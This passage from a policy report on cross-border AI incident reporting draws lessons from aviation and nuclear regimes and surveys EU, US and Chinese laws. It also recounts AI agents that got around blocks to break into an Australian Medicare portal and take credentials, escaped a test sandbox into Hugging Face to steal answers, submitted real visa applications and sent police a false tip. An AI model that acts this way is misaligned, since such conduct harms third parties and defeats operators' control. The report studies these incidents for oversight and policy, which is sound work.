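| Annex 13 | Investigating state to other states, ICAO and the public | Witness statements, cockpit recordings, medical details | Anyone, once the final report is out | 63% of accidents from 2019 to 2023 have a completed report |
| ASRS | Aviation staff to NASA | Names; reporters avoid most penalties for honest mistakes | Anyone, without names | 106,087 reports in 2023 |
| Regulation 376/2014 | Staff to employers, employers to national authorities | Names; staff who made honest mistakes | EU authorities; others on request | Compulsory for listed events |
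| IRS | National coordinators to the IAEA and NEA | The whole report | Authorised users | 37 countries, about 80 reports a year |
| ISACs | Companies to their industry's centre | Contributors' names, if they wish | Members, within limits set by the sender | Poorly measured |

### Secrecy, public money and blame

The success of ASRS is only weak evidence that confidentiality would make states more open, because governments have secrets that pilots do not. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, provides better evidence. It examines governments that have intelligence about another state's secret nuclear work and may want to expose it, but fear revealing a spy or the abilities of their satellites. An international body that can keep secrets lets these governments share their evidence without making it public.

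Carnegie and Carson found that states shared more intelligence with the IAEA after the agency became better at protecting it. The number of suspected nuclear facilities also fell. The agency made these improvements in the early 1990s, when the Cold War had just ended and inspectors had discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, so governments may have had other reasons to share more.

These governments were also informing on others, whereas State A would be reporting a failure by its own company. A secure database would not remove State A's fear that the states reading its report would respond with a ban. *Secrets in Global Governance* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020) extends the argument to trade and investment disputes, in which the sensitive material includes companies' own commercial data. Such data is closer to a report on an AI company's safeguards. The book also identifies a drawback: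 a body that relies on secret evidence gives more influence to the states that supply it, and outsiders cannot check what it was told.

Investigations also need funding, which confidentiality does not provide. Annex 13 makes the state where an aircraft crashes responsible for the investigation. The state normally funds it from taxes, so investigators do not have to collect money from everyone who might learn from the result. But the state may be poor. Public funding can also end. The Multi-State ISAC, which serves US state and local governments, was free to join until federal support ended in September 2025, and it then began charging for membership.

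Separating safety investigations from blame also has drawbacks. Victims may want to know who was responsible, but safety investigators deliberately leave that question to others. Annex 13 does not prevent a prosecution, but prosecutors may have to collect much of the evidence again. For AI incidents, governments would need a second procedure for accountability, as Wei and Heim suggest. Otherwise the public might reasonably see a protected investigation as a favour to the company.

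### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

A correct lesson can fail to reach the people who need it. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The operators thought it had too much water because of a misleading gauge, so they reduced the emergency supply. Fortunately, the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and an operator worked out what was wrong after about 20 minutes.

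The manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had sold similar reactors to other companies. In February 1978 one of its engineers warned colleagues that the same sequence at full power might have damaged the fuel, and proposed new instructions for all operators. Another department worried that the instructions could have harmful side effects, and the company still had not settled the question a year later.

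On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, where a Babcock & Wilcox reactor was running at 97% power. The operators drew the same wrong conclusion and cut the emergency cooling. It took them more than two hours to stop the leak, and about half of the core melted.

A presidential commission later found that these valves had stuck open nine times before at the manufacturer's plants, and that the company had not told its customers. The US nuclear regulator had also investigated the Davis-Besse event but had not passed the lesson to other operators. The engineer's warning came 13 months before the accident, so a faster investigation would not have helped. Nobody in the industry was responsible for getting the lesson to every plant with the same design.

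The International Nuclear Safety Group wrote in *Improving the International System for Operating Experience Feedback* (IAEA, 2008) that smaller warning events would nearly always precede a serious accident at a nuclear plant.

### The 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused a flight-control program called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The same thing had happened on the aircraft's previous flight, but that crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, had regained control by switching off the motor MCAS was using. Their written report left out important symptoms, so the next crew did not know what they were facing.

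Official warnings came quickly. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Both described the symptoms and specified which existing procedure pilots should use, but neither mentioned MCAS, which Boeing had also left out of the pilots' manuals. Boeing told airlines about MCAS a few days later.

In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The crew switched off the motor, as the directive advised, but were flying too fast to move the controls by hand. The crash killed 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days.

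Indonesia published its final report on the Lion Air crash on 25 October 2019, just within the 12-month target but seven months after the second crash. Meeting the deadline therefore did not prevent that crash. The first-week notices came quickly enough, but they gave pilots instructions for coping with a dangerous design when grounding the aircraft would have been safer. A fuller account of the cause in November 2018 might have persuaded some airlines or governments to ground it, though they would have had to overrule both the manufacturer and its regulator.

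Ethiopia did not publish its final report until December 2022. US investigators then published their own comments, complaining that Ethiopia had left the comments out of the report. Annex 13 requires the investigating state either to amend its report in response to such comments or to attach them if the commenting state wishes.

### When a lesson is also a warning

In both cases, many operators were using the same design, so what the first operator learned was a warning to all the others that their own equipment already had the same fault.

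The number of copies determines how urgent the lesson is. Suppose a hidden fault has a 1% chance per year of causing an accident in each machine that contains it, and accidents occur independently:

| Machines with the fault | Average wait for the next accident | Chance of one within 30 days | Chance of one within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10 years | 0.8% | 10% |
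| 100 | 1 year | 8% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 5 weeks | 56% | Over 99% |

A 12-month target for the final report is reasonable when ten machines have the fault, but when a thousand have it, another accident is almost certain before the report comes out. The first accident also makes it more likely that the fault is more dangerous than the machines' designers estimated.

Many companies can build agents on the same AI model and run thousands of copies at once. If the hospital break-in happened because of one engineer's careless setup, the report on causes could wait three months without much harm. But if the model itself tends to exceed the limits on its targets, every company that uses it needs to know immediately. State A should therefore ask early how many other systems share the likely cause and, before the investigation is complete, send out any part of the lesson that others can act on.

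### Few manufacturers, strong regulators and shared liability

Aviation has advantages that other industries may find hard to copy. Boeing and Airbus build most large airliners, so a manufacturer can trace almost every aircraft with a given fault and send its operator instructions. The regulator in the manufacturer's country can require that country's airlines to make the repair, and other countries usually follow. Cybersecurity has far more suppliers, and often nobody knows who is running faulty software. This probably helps explain why its sharing centres have not matched aviation's record, though the presence of attackers also matters.

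Having few manufacturers is not enough to get lessons shared, however. Babcock & Wilcox knew about its valves, and Boeing knew about MCAS. A company that holds most of the information can spread a lesson quickly, but its commercial interests can also delay the lesson everywhere at once.

Voluntary reporting works partly because strong regulators enforce compulsory rules around it. Pilots value the immunity that ASRS offers because the FAA could otherwise suspend their licences. A government that never penalises its AI companies has no comparable immunity to offer them. But relying on one regulator has limits, as when much of the world waited for the FAA's judgement after the Lion Air 737 MAX crash.

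Shared liability gives companies a direct financial interest in one another's safety. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, if damage from a nuclear accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, the owners of all the other large reactors must contribute, currently more than $150 million per reactor. After the Three Mile Island accident, US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and circulates lessons privately. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) argues that the industry policed itself because another serious accident anywhere could ruin every company in it.

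But a version of the liability rule was already in force before Three Mile Island, and the Davis-Besse lesson still did not reach other plants. The amounts were much smaller then, at $5 million per reactor, and the companies had not yet seen what an accident could do to the whole industry. Shared liability seems to have supported the reforms after the accident without being enough to produce them.

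The AI industry is also somewhat concentrated, because a few developers supply the models behind many other companies' products. These developers could reach most of their users as quickly as Boeing can reach airlines. But no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act makes AI developers pay for one another's accidents, and a developer might gain customers from a rival's failure. Governments that want lessons shared across borders will probably have to supply more of the pressure themselves than they did in nuclear power.

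## What other governments could have done with reports of the AI incidents of 2026

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website while researching public spending on skin medicines. Nobody told the government until September. The case is similar enough to the hypothetical hospital break-in to show how useful earlier notice would have been. Both OpenAI and the government have since published a good deal about it.

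### The Medicare breach, day by day

The website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, holds aggregate figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agency called Services Australia runs it. In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, from which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) and ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) supply some of the later dates. In Australian time, the sequence was:

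| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The model fails to get non-public data from another health agency, then breaks into the Medicare portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff find the email during a daily check |
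| 14 September | Staff start testing whether the weakness is real and begin to strengthen the system |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the breach |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes the breach public |
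| 28 September | OpenAI apologises and names four agencies whose websites its models accessed |

Most accounts use the US date of the break-in, 18 June, and so give a delay of 84 days. The actual delay was about 83 days. OpenAI had not noticed the breach for up to 54 of those days, and for at least 29 it knew but had not told Australia.

Australia then needed another 12 days to understand what had happened. OpenAI had offered a briefing in its email. But Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September, according to a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) cites.

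### What OpenAI and the government each say

The two sides broadly agree that the model ran into repeated blocks, found a way around them, read public and non-public files, and wrote files to the server. Neither side has found evidence that the model read anyone's medical records.

Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that on 24 September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the system had not been compromised in any way. Four days later OpenAI published a statement, much of which Gibson reproduces in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The statement lists commands that the model ran on the server, and internal files and credentials that it retrieved. By any ordinary standard, that system was compromised, even if the statistics on it were of little interest. Albanese's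 narrower claim, that the evidence showed no broader compromise of the Services Australia network, is easier to defend.

OpenAI's account also changed. In its email of 10 September, it reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, so an agency that relied on the email would have had less reason to replace its passwords. Early notices will often contain mistakes like this, and correcting them in updates is better than delaying the first notice.

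Albanese objected to both the delay and the use of a public mailbox. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it planned to finish investigating before sending the agencies a full account, and accepts that it should have passed on its early findings. OpenAI thus held back a containment report until it could send something closer to a learning report, a delay that staged reporting is meant to prevent.

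The mailbox mattered less, because fixing it would have saved only a day and a half. The minister responsible for Services Australia said that someone checks it once a day and that many of the messages are hoaxes, according to Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026). A contact point that is always available, like those under the nuclear notification convention, would have solved this cheaply.

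### What a notice in the first week could have done

OpenAI could not have sent a notice in the first week, because it had not noticed the breach. Suppose, though, that its monitoring had caught the model on the first day. OpenAI's statement describes what its models did on each agency's website, and the useful responses differ:

| Agency | What the models did | What a prompt notice would have allowed |
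|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, wrote files | Close the hole, replace the credentials, examine and remove the files |
| Victorian Department of Health | Found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system | Replace the key and decide what it should open |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Obtained configuration data and operational logs through a public mapping tool | Check what the tool gives to any visitor |
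| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded apparently public statistics and failed to bypass access controls | Very little |

None of this would have stopped the model, which had finished its task, and OpenAI found no sign that it had kept a way back in. The remaining danger was that somebody else would find the same hole. If an outsider had a 0.5% chance of finding it on any given day, an invented figure, the chance that someone would have done so is:

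- 3% after a week
- 24% after 54 days, when OpenAI had documented the breach
- 34% after 83 days, when it sent the email

On these numbers, reporting the breach as soon as the company knew would have removed only 10 of the 34 percentage points, because faster reporting cannot do much about a breach that nobody has detected. Coker quotes the security researcher Ax Sharma, who thought the main lesson was how long both OpenAI and the Australian government took to notice.

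Nearly all the work in the table still needed doing after 83 days. Staff confirmed that the hole was real, and the government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. Closing a hole that nobody else has found is just as useful in September as in June, so the notice kept much more of its value than the one in the hospital example, where criminals might soon use the open connection.

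In late September, investigators were still trying to establish which other government systems the agent had affected. Servers often overwrite detailed logs after a few weeks or months, so some of the evidence may have been harder to recover by then. A notice in June would have given investigators a better chance of recovering it.

OpenAI says it trains models on research questions on many subjects, so there is no obvious reason this behaviour would be limited to Australian websites. A Canadian or Japanese official who heard about the Medicare breach in August could have searched the logs of similar statistics portals for the same pattern. A description of the method and the dates of OpenAI's tests would have helped that search more than the name of the Australian agency.

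On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Such a requirement would have been most useful during the 29 days when OpenAI already knew about the incident.

### The Hugging Face breach

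Australia might never have heard about the Medicare breach without a later incident elsewhere. Gulf News reports that in July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and got into the private systems of Hugging Face, where AI developers store and share their work. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes the test as a security evaluation with insufficient safeguards to keep the models away from another company's systems.

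OpenAI disclosed the breach and began to review its earlier training and testing for other organisations that its models might have affected. It searched billions of runs and found the Australian cases in August, so an effort to learn from one incident led to a containment notice about another. Learning reports can help companies and governments know what to look for in records they already have, a benefit that is easy to miss.

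Matias and Zhang note that other developers also found incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. By late September, Anthropic had found that its models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems. Google said that its consumer model, Gemini, had entered multiple systems by guessing login details. The Hugging Face disclosure probably prompted some of this searching, though the timing alone does not prove it.

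News coverage does not identify the three organisations affected in Anthropic's case. A company can improve its own tests without knowing who the victims were, but a government that reads only the public account cannot tell whether any of them is a hospital or power company on its territory. The government may have nothing to add if the developer has told the victims directly, but otherwise it has no way to help them.

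A foreign government could have done little in July to contain the breach at Hugging Face, because the company controlled the affected systems. But if the models had altered files that other people download, every organisation that had downloaded an altered file would have needed a warning, and governments could have helped to reach them.

A government with AI developers on its territory could have applied the lesson immediately by asking them how they isolate their tests and whether they had checked old logs. If it had known only about the Hugging Face case, it might have asked only about hacking tests. But the model that broke into the Medicare portal was given an ordinary research question and permission to use the internet, so a developer that had isolated every cybersecurity test could still have caused that breach. Governments needed both reports to see how widely the problem extended.

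### Who can still stop the harm

The Australian and Hugging Face cases both involve an agent in someone else's computers. Other AI incidents leave foreign governments with more to do, or with almost nothing. A good way to sort them is to ask who can still stop the harm once somebody has noticed it:

| Incident | Who can stop the harm | How long a foreign government has | Report that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
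| An agent inside another country's systems | The organisation that runs the systems | Hours or days if the intruder is active, longer if only the hole remains | Containment, then learning |
| Stolen model weights | Whoever can seize the copies before they spread | Probably hours or days | Containment |
| Openly released weights | Nobody can recall them, but possible targets can defend themselves | Until someone misuses them | A broad warning, then learning |
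| A flaw in a model that its developer serves worldwide | The developer | Usually no deadline of its own | Learning, with notices to anyone already harmed |
| Slow harms with no clear start | Developers, regulators and health services together | Months or years | Learning, at regular intervals |

A developer can stop its agent but cannot repair a foreign server that the agent has compromised, even if people used the agent deliberately. In one case that Gomez and colleagues examine, a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign, but cutting off the attackers' access to Claude would not remove anything they had already installed in a victim's network, so each victim would still need to be notified.

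If a thief has copied a model's weights to a single server, police in the country that hosts the server might be able to seize it. Once the thief has passed the weights on, seizing the server no longer contains them. A government can then still warn likely targets and speed up the repair of known weaknesses, but this work is slower and never complete.

A developer that releases its model's weights openly can't recall them or monitor how people use them. Matias and Zhang argue that reporting therefore has to extend to others in the supply chain, such as the companies that build and run agents. The state where the victim is may then be the first to learn of an incident, and the developer's own government may know nothing about it.

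In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Switching off a developer's service would not stop such a worm. But a government that learned how the worm chooses its targets could protect computers the worm had not yet reached, so a report on how it works would also be an urgent warning.

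When users reach a model through its developer's servers, the developer can correct it for everyone at once, whereas Boeing depended on airlines to ground or repair each 737 MAX. A foreign government can do little to help beyond suspending its own use of the model until it is corrected. It mainly needs to know what went wrong, so that developers on its territory can check their models for the same flaw.

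There are two exceptions. First, Google can change how Gemini behaves, but the owners of systems that Gemini has already entered still have to secure them. Second, a developer may be slow to act. At one point, users of Grok, xAI's model, were producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people shown. In such a case, a foreign regulator can threaten a ban or a fine, but it needs evidence quickly.

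**Slow harms.** Some harms emerge without a single event that would prompt a first notice. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms, but it does suggest that a reporting rule built around single events would miss the problem.

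Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing from banks, which expect a certain amount of fraud and investigate when losses exceed it. Developers would first agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously and report when a rate rises abnormally. Developers' current measures are not comparable. OpenAI counts signs of mental illness, while Anthropic has estimated how often conversations with Claude could seriously undermine a person's judgement or control. Anthropic's estimate was fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but the share grew between late 2024 and late 2025. A health ministry could use regular figures of this kind to plan services or press for changes, but it would gain almost nothing from receiving them within 24 hours.

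### When a warning also reaches attackers

A private notice to Services Australia was enough to get one website repaired, but some flaws affect far too many organisations for that to work. Suppose researchers find a critical flaw in a programming language that millions of websites use. They tell its developers privately, but word leaks before a fix is ready.

A leak of this kind favours attackers. Before a fix exists, a website's owner can do little except restrict access to the site, while an attacker learns where to search. AI tools make the search faster. The safest order is usually to tell the few people who can write the fix, wait until it is ready, and then tell everyone at once.

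Warning many governments about a flaw before it is fixed also carries risks. If each government has a 1% chance of leaking the notice, telling fifty brings the chance of a leak to about 40%. A government might also keep the flaw to itself and use it for espionage. The sending state should therefore ask what each recipient could do before the fix arrives, because early notice to a government that can do nothing adds risk without helping containment.

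The Medicare case raised a smaller version of this problem. Messages the government released show its staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. An announcement on 10 September would have alerted attackers to a weak website several days before its owner confirmed the weakness.

### How ten incidents fared in a stress test

Gomez and colleagues offer the most systematic attempt to decide which AI incidents deserve an international response. They apply eight criteria in order:

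1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude the incident, for example because it is military?
3. Does it involve help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen weights or a developer's loss of control?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that they should count as one cluster?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and is it at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
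6. Does containment require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Has a near miss revealed a failure mode that affects other systems or countries?

A positive answer to the third question leads straight to "escalate", as does severe harm that needs international containment. Near misses with wider relevance, and less severe incidents that matter across borders, lead to "alert". Everything else leads to "discard". The researchers then worked through ten incidents, most of them well documented, asking what the evidence at each stage would have triggered. Five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". Asking instead whether a recipient could still act gives a rather different picture:

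| Incident | Result | Report that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Containment |
| Grok users create sexualised images without consent | Escalate | Both |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Learning |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-made fake news | Escalate | Both |
| A pro-Russian network plants disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Both |
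| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaves a database exposed | Alert | Containment |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a volunteer who rejected its work | Alert | Learning |
| Indian authorities disrupt an alleged ricin plot, with no confirmed AI role | Discard | Neither |
| A military reportedly uses AI to select targets | Discard | Neither |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to alert authorities about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard | Containment |

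"Escalate" and "alert" seem to correspond to containment-oriented and learning-oriented reports. Gomez and colleagues define "escalate" as requiring international coordination, which often means containing something, and "alert" as calling for shared information or help with capacity. The espionage case and the coding agent fit this pattern well.

But severity strongly influences the result, and it does not determine whether anyone can act in time. Psychological harm reached "escalate" although there was no event to contain. The Moltbook exposure reached only "alert" because little harm had occurred, yet it called for very quick action. Security researchers had got into the database in less than three minutes, and it held about 1.5 million tokens that programs use to log in. The owners of those tokens needed to cancel them before a criminal found the database.

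A different gap is that the framework excludes the school shooting, because AI did not cause the attack and was only a possible means of detecting it. That limit is sensible for a system concerned with AI failures, but a warning about a violent user could be among the most valuable messages a company ever sends to another country, whether or not its model contributed to the danger.

The results are also less firm than the three labels suggest. The framework's designers chose the incidents and made the judgements, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. On the scale's quantified descriptions, the Grok images and the psychological harm each scored level 3 in several categories of harm but did not reach level 4 in any. Both reached "escalate" because the designers grouped many small harms and judged the total to be severe, which seems reasonable but leaves a lot to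 the assessor's judgement.

The Medicare breach would be hard to classify for the same reason. Like the invented hospital break-in, it could count as a loss of control and go straight to "escalate", even though Marles called the impact minor. Yet Gomez and colleagues put the coding agent in their "loss of control" domain and classed it only as an "alert". A government official applying the framework on 11 September, with only one short email to go on, could have defended either classification. The next steps, closing the hole and telephoning OpenAI, would have been easier to decide.

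## What AI laws require developers to report, and whether it reaches other states

When OpenAI's model broke into the Medicare portal, no AI law required the company to tell the Australian government. Some jurisdictions require AI developers to report incidents, but each requires reports only to its own authorities. A foreign government learns of an incident only if one of those authorities or the company chooses to tell it.

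### The EU's duty for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" (wording from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). They must report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and to national authorities where appropriate.

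The report is due "without undue delay", with no number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, fills this gap. Its deadlines for a first report run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
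- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law

The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the company has done about it. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved and must analyse the root causes, including any safeguards that failed. The company therefore has to investigate, but neither the Act nor the Code requires it to share the results with other developers.

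According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

### Article 73 and the dates that moved

The Act's other reporting duty, Article 73, concerns "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring or governments use to control migration. The company that supplies the system must report a serious incident to the authority that supervises the market in the country where it happened. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

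Article 73 also allows staged reporting. A company can send an incomplete report first and a complete one later, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). It must also investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. A company that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

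None of this has practical effect yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, rules for stand-alone systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and rules for systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 55.

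It also means that certain companies will send their Article 73 reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority, with the same deadlines.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

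The definition is narrow. It covers loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights, only if this kills or injures someone. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category is deception by a model, which does not have to cause harm.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that both laws take effect at the beginning of 2027 and shorten the deadline to 72 hours. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will be in charge.

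Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that existing laws require incident reports to include little more than the date and a brief summary. California's law requires neither an investigation nor a final report on causes. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents without naming the companies. The summaries could at least show which kinds of incidents recur.

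### China

Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services are mainly about content. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, adjust the model and report to the authorities. The rules set no deadline in hours or days.

China's general cybersecurity rules are much closer to what other countries mean by incident reporting. Since November 2025, companies that run networks have had to report a "relatively major" or worse incident to their province's cyberspace authority within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure have had to report within one hour. The first report covers the affected system, the damage and the measures taken. Within 30 days of dealing with the incident, the company must submit a second report on the causes, who was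 responsible and the lessons learned.

On paper, these rules require the fastest staged reporting of any major AI jurisdiction. But they cover incidents that affect a company's own networks. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into a foreign hospital's network without affecting the company's own systems, the rules might not apply.

### The White House process

In October 2026 a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that AI companies "must immediately disclose" incidents that their models cause or suffer, and promptly repair the damage. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the task force then put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials, and the next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices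 for incidents during training and testing.

The word "must" may overstate the legal obligation, since Fischer and Presta find that no federal law clearly requires these reports. The task force could still considerably influence companies that want good relations with the government.

The voluntary practices go further than the state laws. They cover near misses and "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Under these practices, companies should preserve evidence, analyse root causes, write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

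One of Hoefer's examples shows why a definition based on harm misses so much. Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Nobody processed them, so there was little harm to report, but the model had gone outside its test and used a live government system.

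A duty to disclose immediately also cannot help until the company notices the incident. In July, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned what had happened in early October.

### Short deadlines and containment

A deadline of a few days suggests a containment report, but the recipient also has to be able to do something about the incident. The table applies the classifying questions from the hospital case and adds whether harm must already have occurred:

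| Duty | Can the recipient act on the incident? | First deadline | Event or causes? | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55, with the Code | Sometimes: the AI Office can require changes to the model | 2 to 15 days | Event, then causes | Usually, though the Code includes cybersecurity breaches |
| Article 73 | Yes: the authority can restrict the system in its own country | 2 to 15 days | Event, then causes | Yes |
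| SB 53, ordinary report | Rarely | 15 days | Event | Yes, except for deception |
| SB 53, urgent report | Yes, if the developer picks the right authority | 24 hours | Event | Yes, except for deception |
| RAISE Act | Rarely | 72 hours | Event | Yes, except for deception |
| Chinese cybersecurity rules | Yes, inside China | 1 to 4 hours | Event, then causes | Yes, to a network or its data |
| US voluntary practices | Possibly | None with legal force | Both | No |

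The report goes to a regulator or another official body, not directly to a named affected party or to anyone who could learn from it. That body then has to find the affected party or spread the lesson.

A short reporting deadline does not guarantee an early warning. Europe's shortest deadline applies when the disruption of critical infrastructure is already "serious and irreversible". The warning therefore comes too late to prevent that disruption, though it could still protect other users of the same system. If an agent had entered a power company's network but not yet switched anything off, the deadline would not apply, even though a warning would be most useful then.

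California's 24-hour report is the closest of the Western reporting duties to a pure containment report, because it concerns an imminent danger and goes to someone who can respond. But the event must first qualify as a critical safety incident. If an agent has entered a hospital's network and nobody has been hurt yet, the intrusion qualifies only if the agent also deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

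The 15-day report arrives too late to help with containment and doesn't include enough detail for learning. It is best understood as a form of oversight, since officials learn that a serious event has occurred and can ask further questions. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter, but that makes little difference to the report's role.

### The Hugging Face breach as a legal test

California officials said that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief that the think tank published in September. Arnold and Llerena had already explained in July why the breach might fall outside the laws of all three US states. Nobody was injured, which left only the deception category. That category has three conditions, and an incident must meet all of them:

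- **The model deceived its developer to get around its controls.** The agents escaped their isolated environment to steal the answers to a test. But they may simply have used every available means without trying to hide it.
- **This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the deception.** The condition is arguably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and did not intend an attack on a real company.
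- **The incident demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, because the damage was so far from mass injury.

They object that a company may need to investigate before it can tell whether the conditions for reporting are met, even though the purpose of reporting is to produce that information. This is a serious flaw, because a developer that investigates less will know less about whether its model was deceptive and can more easily conclude in good faith that it has nothing to report.

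OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta point out that the breach arguably fell outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, because it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. In their Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that this breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

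The Code makes OpenAI's position harder to defend than the definition alone does. OpenAI signed the Code, and a hack of another company by OpenAI's own models fits best under the five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. A developer that had not signed could more easily argue that it owed no report.

Another objection is that the Act might not apply to a model still in testing. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains the three definitions behind this objection. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before their release, a provider is a company that places a model on the market, and placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. At least one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. If the objection succeeds, the Act will miss incidents at the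 stage when developers use their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

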